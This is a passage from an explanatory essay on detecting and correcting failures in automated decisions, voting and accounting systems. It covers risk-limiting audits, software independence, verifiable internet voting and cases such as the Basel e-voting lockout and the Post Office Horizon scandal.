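Records and software may also make it easier to detect unfair decisions. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compares two studies of racial bias that he worked on. For the first, he and a colleague sent employers fictitious résumés that differed mainly in names, such as Jamal or Brendan, and counted the replies. The second examined a program that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Black patients were sicker than white patients to whom it gave the same score. The program predicted medical costs as a stand-in for need, and the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients.

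The résumé study took months of undercover work, while the hospital study relied mostly on statistics. Mullainathan, with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, has generalized from this contrast, arguing that handing a decision to an algorithm could expose a bias that would have stayed hidden in a person's head. A manager who rejects an applicant can give a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it. An investigator can't rerun the manager's decision with a different name on the application, but can change one detail at a time in what an algorithm is given and see whether the answer changes. The investigator can also examine what the designers chose for the algorithm to predict and which data they chose for it to learn from, because they had to specify both.

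This requires a lot of access. To find out what the algorithm would have done, an investigator needs the version that made the decision and the inputs it received. If the system can give different answers to the same question, as many AI systems do, the investigator has to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer comes up. To examine the designers' choices, the investigator needs the training data and a record of the outcome they chose to predict. A search for group differences also requires data on who belongs to which group and a separate measure of what the right decision would have been.

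In the hospital study, the program did not take race as an input, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The researchers found the bias only because they could compare the scores with a separate measure, medical records showing how ill the patients were.

Researchers can examine human decisions in a similar way. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure of unjustified disparities that works for both kinds of decision. It would detect, for example, an employer favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, whatever the employer intended. The main advantage of algorithms is therefore that researchers can test an individual decision or a particular system. The résumé study, as Mullainathan admits, found bias on average but could not show that any one firm was at fault.

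The company that sells or runs the system usually controls who can inspect it, and may have commercial reasons to refuse access. Kleinberg and his co-authors recognise this, and say that the benefit depends on rules requiring organisations to keep the records and make them available. The people affected can rarely investigate, since a patient who misses out on extra care may never learn that a program was involved. The hospital program shows what inspection can reveal, but it was already in wide use when the researchers examined it, so a widespread failure had stayed invisible until somebody with the right data looked for it.

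### Repairing a shared fault

Once someone finds a fault in software, one change can correct it everywhere. Mullainathan's team and the manufacturer each built a prototype that would fix the bias in the hospital program. The team also offered health systems free help building a fairer version, and many accepted. Mullainathan contrasts this with training people to overcome their implicit biases, which seems to have a modest effect at best. A hospital correcting the same bias in a thousand doctors would have to change each doctor's habits, and then those of new staff.

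Someone still has to install the correction, which many users had not done when the Slammer worm struck. An update can also spread a new fault to every user as quickly as it spreads a repair. And an update only helps with future cases, so someone would still have to find the patients whom the hospital program had wrongly passed over and review their care one by one.

Repair is easy because the design is shared, and a design can be shared without a computer. Palm Beach County could have prevented thousands of mistakes by changing one ballot layout before the election, and the supervisor said afterwards that she would never use that layout again. An election office can also reduce errors at every counting table by adopting a better procedure, although it has to train the counters.

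### The same average with a different spread

Even if automation reduces the average number of errors, it may make a very bad year more likely. Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 claims a year. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of getting each claim wrong, the expected number of errors is 1,000 a year. Now suppose that software has a 2% chance each year of a fault that gets half the claims wrong, and otherwise makes no errors. The expected number is 0.02 × 50,000, which is also 1,000.

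| | Clerks | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation (a measure of spread) | About 31 | 7,000 |
| Errors in most years | 900 to 1,100 | None |
| Errors when the software fault occurs | Not applicable | 50,000 |
| Chance of ten years without an error | Practically zero | 82% |

If the software fault had only a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, the expected number of errors would fall to 250, a quarter of the clerks' total. An insurer that pays £20 to correct each error should then choose the software. But if 50,000 wrong payments in one year would bankrupt the insurer, it might reasonably keep the clerks. The average is even less useful for elections, because scattered errors mostly cancel out, while those from a software fault may not.

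The example also makes it harder to rely on experience. Willemson says that the only reliable way to discover a voting system's problems is to use it, and compares internet voting with the Comet, an early jet airliner. After two Comets crashed in 1954, engineers learned to give aircraft windows rounded corners. But everyone knows when an airliner crashes. With a 2% chance of a fault each year, the insurer's software would probably run for ten years without one, and its record would look perfect for even longer if nobody noticed the first fault.

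The fault causes 50,000 errors only if it continues all year. If someone notices it after a week, it affects about 960 claims, slightly fewer than the clerks get wrong every year. With a 2% chance of such a fault, the expected number of errors then falls from 1,000 a year to about 19.

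## The case that an independent record decides the matter

The insurer can catch a software fault in its first week only if someone can check the software's output against something else. On the third view, being able to make that check matters more than whether a person or a machine does the work. Automation does not harm detection as long as evidence the software cannot alter survives and people use it.

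### Software independence

Rivest and NIST's John Wack named this idea "software independence" in a 2006 draft for the committee preparing new US voting guidelines, and Rivest published a revised version in 2008. A software-independent system may contain undetected bugs, since nobody can find all the errors in a large program, but no such bug can cause an undetectable change in the result.

To apply the definition, Rivest suggests imagining an attacker who can secretly replace all the voting software. The attacker could change the winner undetected if the votes exist only in a voting computer's memory, but not if voters fill in paper ballots that a scanner counts, because people can count the paper themselves. Rivest's maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." The software itself is not accepted as evidence because it is too hard to evaluate, so the definition avoids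 the difficulties that Enguehard and Lehn found with testing, proving and reviewing programs.

NIST had considered letting machines from two vendors each keep a record of the vote, but Rivest and Wack advised against it because voters would then depend on software for both records. The independent record also has to cover the step being checked. For example, if a polling station uses paper ballots but its electronic register prints nothing when a voter signs in, people can check how the scanner read the ballots but not whether the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

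Rivest and Wack also define a strong form of software independence, in which officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. Whether a machine meets this definition can depend on the law. Suppose a voting computer prints each vote for the voter to check. If the law treats the printouts as official ballots, officials can count them and declare the right winner, so the system is strongly software independent. If the law lets officials use the printouts only to show that something went wrong, voters have to vote again, and the system is weakly software independent.

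Neither form covers mistakes that occur before the voter chooses. Rivest gives the example of software that shows one candidate's name in slightly brighter letters. The butterfly ballot had a similar effect without any software.

### What counts as detectable

The US guidelines adopted the principle in 2021 and extended it to hardware. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues (2023) tried to express it mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* and found several gaps. Read literally, the original definition has no penalty for false alarms, so a system that rejected every result would qualify because it would never accept a wrong one.

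A bigger gap is that "undetectable" means little until someone specifies the methods of detection. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define software independence relative to a set of audits, which must be legal and practical. A box of ballots does not make a fault detectable if the law forbids anyone to open it. The set of audits can also grow, just as DNA tests added to the methods of criminal investigation.

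Detection may also be possible but unlikely. Jamroga and colleagues imagine an election in which a scanner reads paper ballots and officials publish all the scans. Auditors count the scans, then pick a single paper ballot at random and compare it with its scan. This system meets the original definition, because the auditors might pick a ballot whose scan the software has altered. But if the software has altered 2% of the scans, they have only a 2% chance of picking one.

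The 2023 definition replaces the yes-or-no test with two probabilities. The first, ε, is the largest chance that the checks reject a correct result, and the second, δ, is the largest chance that they accept a wrong one. Somebody who ignored the evidence and rejected results at random would have ε + δ = 1, whatever the chance of rejection, so useful checks must have a sum below 1. An automatic recount of well-kept paper ballots achieves zero for both if the counters make no mistakes.

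A method of detecting failures works only if someone uses it. Rivest counts a scanner system as software independent even if no one audits it, because the ballots are still there to audit, though he thinks officials should always audit them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) reports that about three quarters of American voters in the 2016 presidential election used systems with paper records that they could check. But no state had adequate rules for keeping the paper safe or for checking enough of it by hand, and many had laws that made it hard even for well-funded candidates to get a check. Software independence provides only the auditability in a formula by the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner, which Rivest and Virza endorse in *Software Independence Revisited*: "evidence = auditability + auditing".

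### How a risk-limiting audit works

Stark proposed the first method for risk-limiting audits in 2008. Such an audit has a high, preset chance of correcting the result if the reported winner did not win. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong result. With a limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result, and it never overturns a right one.

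Bernhard and colleagues point out that officials could meet this definition by drawing lots and counting every ballot by hand 95% of the time. The aim of a practical audit is to give the same guarantee with much less work when the result is right. Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011), in *SOBA*, describe one that goes roughly like this:

1. Officials check that the paper trail is trustworthy. They compare the number of ballots printed with the numbers voted, unused and spoiled, and look for gaps in the records of who held the ballots. If they cannot show that the ballots are complete and unaltered, they should not declare any winner.
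2. They commit themselves to the machine's reading of every ballot before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine.
3. Someone rolls ten-sided dice in public. The numbers go into a published program that selects ballots at random, so observers can repeat the selection themselves.
4. People read each selected ballot and compare it with the machine's reading. If a ballot is missing, they assume the worst and treat it as a vote for the runner-up.
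5. The auditors stop if the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner won.
6. Otherwise they draw more ballots. If the evidence is still weak when they reach a preset maximum, they count all the remaining ballots by hand, and the hand count decides the result.

The size of the sample depends on the margin. Call the winner's reported lead, as a share of all ballots, μ. Misreading one ballot can add at most two votes to this lead, by taking a vote from the runner-up and giving it to the winner. For the reported winner to have really lost or tied, the machine must therefore have misread at least a share μ/2 of the ballots. If auditors draw n ballots at random, the chance of missing all the misread ones is at most (1 − μ/2)^n. They can stop without having found an error once this is no larger than α. With one small adjustment, this is the formula that UC Berkeley's *Introduction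 to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* derives from Stark's work:

n = ln α / ln(1 − μ/(2γ))

The adjustment, γ, is slightly above 1. It makes the sample a little larger, so that a single badly misread ballot does not force a full hand count. With the Berkeley notes' value of 1.039, a 10% margin and a 5% risk limit require 61 ballots.

The number of voters does not appear in the formula, so 61 ballots are enough for a town or a country. Stark (2023) calculates that a variant of the method could confirm a presidential result in California with about 70 ballots from the whole state, if the reported results are accurate. Closer contests require more ballots, about 620 for a margin of 1% and about 6,200 for a margin of 0.1%.

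These numbers assume that the sample contains no errors. An error that helped the winner weakens the evidence, so the auditors have to look at more ballots:

| Error found in the sample (10% margin, 5% risk limit) | Ballots needed |
|---|---|
| None | 61 |
| The machine recorded one blank ballot as a vote for the winner | 75 |
| The machine recorded one vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner | 128 |

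At the same margin and risk limit, the audit in *SOBA* starts with 84 ballots, a sample large enough that the auditors can stop there even if one ballot turns out like the blank one in the table.

### Secrecy and the recount circle

Enguehard and Lehn argued that ballot secrecy rules out the record that would expose a change to the votes. A risk-limiting audit partly avoids this problem, because it needs a link between each ballot and the machine's reading of it, but not between the ballot and the voter. Officials can create that link by numbering the ballots after mixing them. This would not have worked for the CNRS vote, because each card carried the voter's own number.

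Publishing the machine's readings can still threaten secrecy. One sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of votes. A vote buyer could tell a voter to choose an unusual combination in the minor contests, then look for it in the published records. Under the *SOBA* method, officials publish the votes for each contest separately, with scrambled ballot numbers. They reveal the numbers only for the ballots in the sample, and they cannot secretly substitute other ballots because the scrambled numbers are already public. A more practical obstacle is that some voting systems keep no record of individual ballots, or make it difficult to match the records to the paper.

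A law requiring these audits after every election removes the circularity in recounts, because the sample itself triggers a full hand count if one is necessary. Enguehard and Lehn's practical objection to counting thousands of ballots would then apply only when the result was close or the machine had made errors.

The audit still depends on the paper. A result counts as "correct" if it matches a full hand count of the ballots, so an audit will confirm the wrong winner if somebody swapped the ballots first and the check in step 1 missed it. It will also do so if a machine printed the wrong names and the voters did not notice. Jamroga and colleagues cite several studies which found that voters rarely check such printouts. A risk-limiting audit therefore replaces trust in software with trust in the people who look after the boxes, so Willemson's doubts about seals and observers fully apply.

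### Widespread faults are easier to catch

The reasoning behind the sample size also applies outside elections. If a fault affects a share p of cases and someone checks n randomly chosen cases, the chance of finding at least one affected case is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Share of cases affected | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
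| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of checks needed to find a small fault is roughly three divided by the share of cases it affects. A fault that affects a hundred times as many cases therefore takes about a hundredth as many checks to find. Where an independent record exists, random checks find widespread faults first, which reverses part of the substitution claim. When the insurer's software failed, it got half the claims wrong. A clerk who rechecked five random claims a week would have had a 97% chance of finding the fault in its first week.

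Rare faults are hard to find. Many businesses can tolerate this, because a fault that affects 0.01% of 100,000 claims harms only ten customers. But in a close election, a rare fault can change the result. If the margin is 0.1%, switching 0.05% of the votes would produce a tie, and auditors would need to check about 6,000 votes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was switched.

The calculation makes some assumptions that may not hold:

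- **The checks are unpredictable.** If an attacker knows which cases people will check, the software can handle those correctly and alter the rest.
- **The checker recognises a wrong case.** If checkers miss half the errors they look at, they need about twice as many checks. If they make the same mistake as the machine, no number of checks will help.
- **The affected cases do not all sit in one place.** Suppose software misreads every ballot in one of 1,000 equally large polling stations. A national random sample needs about 3,000 ballots for a 95% chance of including one of them, but drawing one ballot from each station would find the fault for certain with 1,000.
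- **One wrong case is enough to raise the alarm.** If ordinary mistakes affect 1% of cases, 299 checks will turn up about three errors even when there is no shared fault. Checkers then have to look for a pattern, such as errors that all favour the same candidate.

The second assumption is the most demanding because it requires somebody to know the right answer. Anyone who can read can get it from a paper ballot, but finding it for a medical diagnosis or an AI system's legal advice may take an expert or several years.

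### End-to-end verifiable voting

Internet voting leaves no paper ballots to sample. Cryptographers have tried to create an independent record in another way, by letting voters check the election themselves. Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-end verifiability*, explain the idea by starting with an election that has no secrecy. Officials publish every voter's name and vote. Each voter can check her own entry, and anyone can add up the votes. To restore secrecy, officials publish the votes in encrypted form, next to the voters' names. Voters and observers then need three checks:

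- **Cast as intended.** The voter has to know that the encrypted vote contains her choice. After the device has encrypted the vote, she can either cast it or challenge it. If she challenges, someone decrypts the vote so that she can see what it contained. She then discards it and starts again. The device has to encrypt the vote before she decides, so it cannot cheat only on the votes that nobody will challenge.
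- **Recorded as cast.** She keeps a receipt that identifies the encrypted vote without showing her choice. Later she looks for it on the public list.
- **Tallied as recorded.** Anyone can check a mathematical proof that the total matches the list. In some systems, officials shuffle the encrypted votes before decrypting them, and prove that the shuffle changed none of them. In others, they add up the votes while these are still encrypted and decrypt only the total.

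Most of these checks require software, but voters can choose whose software to use. A newspaper or a losing party can write its own program. If a program finds an error in the count, it should be able to show exactly where, so that others can confirm the error.

End-to-end verifiability is stronger than software independence because it also protects against dishonest officials. Jamroga and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system in which one trusted official privately counts the paper ballots and compares the total with the scanner's. The software cannot change the result without the official noticing, so the system is software independent. But the official could announce a false result, and no voter could tell.

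The voters who check act as the random sample, as in the Estonian calculation. *vVote* (2014), which describes an Australian system of this kind, gives the chance that F altered votes all go undetected as (1 − r)^F, where r is the probability that each voter checks. If 5% of voters check and somebody alters 100 votes at random, the chance that at least one affected voter notices is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, however many people voted.

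Voters used vVote in polling places in the Australian state of Victoria in 2014. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015) reports that people looked up 13.4% of the receipts and that nobody complained of an altered or missing vote. At that rate, altering 21 votes would have carried a 95% risk of detection. The paper concludes with 95% confidence that lost or altered votes did not change the outcome, even in the closest race. The 95% figure covers only the recording of votes, and it assumes that an attacker could not have guessed which voters would look up their receipts.

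Some systems rely less on voters to check votes. *Electryo, In-person Voting with Transparent Voter Verifiability and Eligibility Verifiability* (2021) proposes keeping a paper record of the encrypted votes so that independent auditors can check more of them. This works in a polling place, but people voting at home on a phone would not produce a paper record.

### The dispute over VoteSecure

In November 2025 the American company Free & Fair released VoteSecure, open-source software meant to make voting by phone end-to-end verifiable. It had developed the software for the organisation behind the Mobile Voting Project, for which Nix wrote. Computer scientists soon criticised VoteSecure, and it was the main target of the statement that 21 of them signed in January 2026. The signatories include Rivest, Stark and two others who helped write the 2015 introduction to end-to-end verifiability. They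 have argued for independent records for years, and they object that internet voting does not provide one.

Their first objection is that few voters will check. Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project’s vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps* (2025) uses a figure of 7% for voters who do even a simple check, such as looking at a paper printout, and questions how many would follow a more complicated procedure that needs at least two computers. On its own, this objection is weaker than it looks, because if 7% of voters did check, an attacker who altered 100 votes at random would have a more than 99.9% chance of being detected. For the objection to hold, the share of voters who check would have to be far lower, or the attacker would have to know who they were.

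The second objection is that the checking app may show a false result. Malware that has changed a vote on a phone can still display the voter's original choice there. The voter therefore needs a separate device, which malware might also infect, as critics of the Estonian system warned. Letting her choose the checking software protects her from a dishonest election office, but not from malware on her own devices. Gat (2026) worries that such systems force people to trust software or outside experts, and proposes a polling-booth scheme that voters can check without software.

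The third objection is the most serious. According to the CITP Blog statement, voters who catch the system altering their votes cannot prove it to election officials. Suppose 100,000 people vote, malware alters 1,000 of the votes, and 5% of voters check. About 50 people will complain, but 50 liars could make the same complaints about an honest election. If officials hold a new election whenever this happens, any small group can cancel an election it expects to lose. If they ignore the complaints, the attack succeeds. Voters have completed the first two stages of detection by noticing the fault and reporting it, but nobody can prove it. Rivest's definition does not require proof, so a system can be software independent and still leave officials in this position.

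Researchers call the missing property dispute resolution, a third party's ability to decide correctly who is telling the truth. Some polling-place systems have it, at least in part. Takoma Park, Maryland, used one of them, Scantegrity II, for a city election. Voters see a short code on the ballot, usually two letters, only when they mark their choice. A voter whose vote goes missing can quote the code as evidence. If all pairs of letters are equally likely, a liar has a 1 in 676 chance of guessing the code, so 50 liars would probably all guess wrong. Benaloh and colleagues also suggest that testers cast dummy votes in public during the election, where observers can film any cheating.

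These methods rely on paper or witnesses, which people voting at home generally lack. One exception is Remotegrity, which sent Takoma Park's remote voters codes on paper by post. Rivest and Virza say it lets voters prove tampering without revealing how they voted, but call the procedure complex. The signatories' claim that no workable method exists is therefore too broad if it includes systems that use the post. But relying on posted codes makes voting less convenient than voting by phone alone, and brings back the risk of lost mail.

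The signatories also found faults specific to VoteSecure. It lets people check a vote and then cast that same vote, so a voter could use the check to prove her choice to a buyer. Two researchers described a "clash attack", in which voters who make the same choice receive the same receipt. Each voter finds the receipt on the public list and is satisfied, although the list contains one vote where there should be two. The attacker can then replace the missing vote with his own.

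VoteSecure's developers, Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman, replied that they share many of their critics' goals but differ about what is "achievable—and meaningful" when people vote unsupervised. The signatories take this as an admission that the criticisms are accurate and that the developers know no better way. In the passage they quote, the developers accept only that voting at home has limits, not that the checks are useless. Elsewhere, Kiniry and Zimmerman acknowledge that failures in remote voting may be hard for voters or officials to detect. They add that remote voting can help people who can neither reach a polling place nor rely on the post, and that some American military and overseas voters already return their ballots by email or fax.

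The case for voting by phone therefore depends largely on how the person would otherwise vote. A soldier who now emails her ballot cannot check that it arrived unaltered, so even a check that proves nothing to officials would give her some protection. A voter who could fill in a paper ballot at a polling station would lose a record that auditors can use if he voted by phone instead. The signatories compare phone voting with paper ballots, and their case is strong there. Neither side can yet point to results from real elections. Free Speech For People (2026), a group that campaigns against internet voting, noted in July that VoteSecure still could not be used until a voting-system maker built it into a product.

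## What known failures in voting and accounting systems show

Electronic voting and accounting systems have failed, or turned out to have serious flaws, often enough that the three positions can be compared with real events. The comparison depends on how many people a fault affected, who noticed it and how soon, and whether anyone could prove it and correct it.

### Totals that could not be right

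In Belgium's federal election of 18 May 2003, voters in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, voted on computers that recorded each vote on a magnetic card. When officials added up the results that night, one candidate had more personal votes than her party's total allowed. They read all the cards again, and her count fell by 4,096 while everyone else's stayed the same.

The experts who monitored Belgium's electronic voting tested the computer and could not reproduce the fault. Their best clue was the number of extra votes, 4,096. Computers store numbers as rows of ones and zeros, in which each position is worth twice the one to its right, and the thirteenth position from the right is worth 4,096. The experts concluded that this digit had probably flipped from zero to one in the computer's memory. Nobody knows what flipped it, though people often blame a cosmic ray, which can have this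 effect.

The officials noticed the error because the total was impossible. If the seventh digit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 64 votes, and that might have looked normal. The officials could correct the total because they still had the magnetic cards, which did not depend on the computer that failed. The cards would not meet Rivest's standard, because people cannot read them and a faulty voting computer could have written the wrong votes to them.

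Northampton County, Pennsylvania, caught a similar failure in November 2019. Its new touchscreen machines printed each voter's choices on a paper card. Nick Corasaniti reported in *The New York Times* that the first electronic results gave Abe Kassis, a Democrat running for judge, 164 votes out of about 55,000 ballots. Officials counted the paper cards overnight and found that Kassis had received about 26,000 votes and won by about 1,000. The county and the manufacturer later blamed setup mistakes that testing before the election had missed.

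A smaller fault could have done more harm. If the machines had dropped 4% of Kassis's votes, he would have lost by about 40 votes, and the result would have looked ordinary. The paper ballots would still have shown that he won, but someone would have needed a reason to check them, or a law requiring a risk-limiting audit. A random sample of about 160 ballots would have had a 95% chance of including at least one dropped vote.

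In 2023, voting machines in the same county swapped some voters' choices on two judges when printing them. Voters saw the mistake on their cards, but officials said the machines had still recorded the votes correctly. Voters therefore had to disregard the part of the record they could read, which makes it harder to rely on paper to settle disputes.

### The ballot box that Basel could not open

Since 2023 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had been running an online voting trial for citizens living abroad and some voters with disabilities. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) reports that about 10,300 people abroad and 30 voters with disabilities were eligible to vote online in the federal referendums of 8 March 2026. The votes cast online reached the electronic ballot box safely, but nobody could decrypt them.

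Swiss Post's voting system protects secrecy by splitting the ability to open the ballot box between two groups. *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), by the Canton de Neuchâtel with officials from four other cantons, explains the procedure these cantons follow. The administrators hold one password, and the electoral commission, which supervises them, holds another. Both passwords are required to open the box, so neither group can read the votes alone, and if either password is lost, nobody can read them. Each password is a random string of 50 characters. Nineteen would have been secure enough, but the cantons wanted passwords too long for anyone to memorise both.

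Each password was kept only on three USB sticks, two of them backups, which open with a PIN. After ten wrong PINs, a stick permanently erases its contents, which protects it from a thief but also means its owners can lock themselves out. During preparations, officials use the passwords to decrypt a test ballot box to make sure everything works.

On Thursday 5 March, Basel-Stadt told the body that handles e-voting emergencies that it might have lost access to the administrators' password. The canton informed the public at 4 p.m. on Friday, when the electronic ballot box held about 1,800 votes. On Saturday evening it announced that every attempt to open the box had failed. A government spokesman told Swissinfo that staff had entered the correct code on all three sticks and none had worked.

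By then the box held 2,048 votes, about 250 of which had arrived after the canton's first figure. The total is also a power of two, but apparently by coincidence, since it is the number of votes cast. Luca Urgese, a member of the cantonal parliament, asked in *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt, 2026) whether the canton had closed the voting site or put a warning on it, and if not, why not.

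Some voters heard about the problem in time but could do nothing about it. One woman abroad asked for another way to vote, and the canton told her it was too late. Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* reports that Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician who lives just across the French border, stood outside the city hall with a sign saying her vote didn't count.

The missing votes did not change the outcome, because the federal results were clear and the ballot included no cantonal proposals. The canton waited until 21 March, the last date the law allowed, to publish its final result, in case somebody could open the box. The Federal Chancellery acknowledged that failing to count the votes violated the voters' political rights. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of the national parliament, said that a very close result would have meant repeating the vote.

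The cause of the loss is less clear. According to the first announcement, reported in Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt*, there were no signs of manipulation by outsiders. Prosecutors then opened a criminal investigation, saying police specialists had found grounds for an initial suspicion of electoral fraud. The canton ordered an external investigation and suspended its e-voting trial until the end of 2026. A later Swissinfo report mentions irregularities in the use of the sticks but does not specify them. On 9 June the other cantons were still waiting for the findings of the external investigation.

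Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, by a security researcher who has spent years looking for flaws in the Swiss Post system, argues that three sticks would not all fail at once by chance. The researcher thinks it more likely that someone with access to the sticks entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. This is speculation from public documents, and it assumes the sticks held the electoral commission's passwords, but the cantons say the missing password was the administrators'.

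The researcher is probably right that the failures had a common cause. If each stick had an independent one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. But the common cause could have been a single mistake rather than sabotage, if the same staff had looked after all three sticks in the same way. The backups would then have been no more use than the spare computers in Geer's monoculture.

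The Basel-Stadt failure supports Enguehard and Lehn on magnitude, since one fault disabled the canton's entire online vote. It contradicts them on visibility, because officials saw the problem three days before voting day, while people could still vote online, although noticing it did not help much. The encrypted votes survived intact, but the third view needs qualifying because an intact record is useful only if somebody can read it.

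For voters abroad, online voting should be compared with postal voting. Switzerland had promoted online voting partly because postal votes from abroad often arrived late or not at all. Each of those failures is small, and the voter and the canton may never learn of it. Automation replaced these small, mostly invisible failures with one large, visible failure, which is the opposite of what the substitution claim predicts about visibility. Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026) points out that, with the trial suspended, voters abroad may again get their papers too late and people with impaired vision can no longer vote independently.

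The other cantons decided to keep an extra copy of the administrators' password on an offline, encrypted computer in a safe. They also checked whether anyone could open the safe alone, for instance with an emergency key. The Swiss Federal Chancellery called a repeat very unlikely and licensed three cantons to hold online votes in June (*Media releases*, 2026). The extra copy makes another lockout less likely, but it also adds a place from which the password could be stolen.

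### Voters locked out in New South Wales

An online system can also fail by keeping voters out. In December 2021, iVote, the online voting system in New South Wales, Australia, could not handle demand on the day of the local elections. Some people who had applied to use it never received their login details.

Everyone affected could see that something was wrong, and the state's electoral commission admitted it the same day. It was harder to find out whether the failure could have changed any results. The commission had records of who had applied, so it could compare the number of people shut out with the closeness of each contest. In three contests, in Kempsey, Singleton and Shellharbour, a few dozen missing votes could have changed who was elected. The commission itself asked the state's Supreme Court to cancel those results. The court did so in March 2022, and voters went back to the polls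 in July.

The iVote failure went about as well as a widespread failure can, because the people harmed knew about it, the operator had an incentive to admit it, and the court could order a remedy. Even so, the remedy took nearly eight months, and the commission did not use iVote in the next state election.

### Flaws that outsiders found

In September 2010, Washington, DC, invited the public to attack its new online voting system in a mock election, a few weeks before it planned to use the system for overseas voters. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (2012), by Scott Wolchok, Eric Wustrow and two colleagues at the University of Michigan, reports that their team gained almost complete control of the server within 48 hours of the system's launch. The team changed every vote and discovered how almost everyone had voted.

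Officials took nearly two business days to notice the intrusion, even though the team had made the system play the University of Michigan's fight song after people voted. The researchers think officials might have taken far longer without the music. The city had equipment for detecting intruders but had not set it up to inspect the encrypted traffic the team used to get in. After the intrusion, the city abandoned its plan to let voters return ballots through the system.

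No real votes were at stake, and the researchers were skilled and had permission, so the trial is weak evidence of how often criminals break into elections. It is better evidence about detection, because it is a rare case in which someone knew exactly when an intrusion began and could time the response.

The example of New South Wales is less conclusive. During voting in the March 2015 state election, J. Alex Halderman, who had led the Michigan team, and Vanessa Teague found that the iVote site relied on an outside service with weak security, which an attacker could have used to change votes. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that about 66,000 people had voted before the electoral commission fixed the problem, and that the last seat in the upper house was decided by roughly 3,200 votes.

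Voters could phone a separate service to hear their recorded vote. The commission said that 1.7% of them did so and that none found anything wrong. If an attacker had altered 1,600 votes at random, at least one of those votes would almost certainly have belonged to someone who checked. But Halderman and Teague argue that an attacker could also have misled people about how to check. Nobody has shown that anyone changed a vote, though the possibility can't be entirely ruled out.

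A much simpler mistake affected the same election. The online ballot paper left out the group-voting boxes for two parties, and about 19,000 people voted before officials corrected it. Like the butterfly ballot, this was a visible fault in a shared design, and nobody could restore the missing option for people who had already voted.

In 2019, Swiss Post planned to introduce a voting system that would prove mathematically that it had shuffled and counted the votes without changing any. It published the code in February. In March, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, by Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, showed that the check on this proof was flawed. A dishonest insider could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the flaw separately.

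The new version had not yet been used in a real vote, so the flaw affected no votes. But Swiss Post said the flaw had already been identified in 2017 and its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it. Less than two weeks before a state election, the New South Wales commission acknowledged that its iVote system, also supplied by Scytl, had the same flaw. After researchers found another flaw, this time in the version cantons were already using, Swiss Post withdrew that version too.

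Defenders of automation can fairly say that outsiders found the flaw within weeks because they could read the code, and that nobody can read a dishonest election official's intentions. Enguehard and Lehn would reply that expert reviewers had already missed the flaw or failed to get it fixed. On the third view, a mathematical proof is independent evidence only if the method of checking it is sound. This check was faulty, so an observer who ran it in a rigged election would have seen the proof pass.

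### One system and hundreds of separate shortfalls

In 1999, Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied and maintained by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, entered each sale or payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock they should have. If they counted less than that, the Post Office generally demanded that they make up the difference.

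Sub-postmasters noticed the shortfalls straight away. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Llandudno in Wales, complained about Horizon in 2000 and refused to pay for losses he could not explain. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Bates could see only his own branch's accounts, and many sub-postmasters later recalled helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem.

The sub-postmasters had little chance of discovering the pattern themselves. In 2013, investigators hired by the Post Office revealed that one software defect had affected 62 branches and another had affected 14. The network had about 11,500 branches, so even the larger defect affected only about one in 200. A sub-postmaster who asked neighbouring branches would probably have found that their accounts balanced. A shared cause became much easier to suspect after *Computer Weekly* published seven sub-postmasters'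 stories together in 2009.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on evidence from Horizon, mostly for theft or false accounting. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Sub-postmasters therefore faced the same circular problem that Enguehard described for recounts.

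In December 2019, the High Court found in a case brought by 555 claimants that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and had done so. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. In the first volume of its final report, published in July 2025, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry put the number of people eligible for compensation at about 10,000 and found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

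Horizon is the strongest case for the substitution claim. A clerk's mistake in a paper ledger affected one branch, and an auditor could follow the arithmetic on the page. Horizon's faults showed up as losses at many branches, but each loss looked like a theft or a local mistake, so their common cause stayed hidden.

Software explains only part of this. The inquiry concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data were always accurate. Fujitsu's engineers had records of some of the bugs. Better reporting inside the two organisations could have exposed the pattern years earlier, without any change to the technology.

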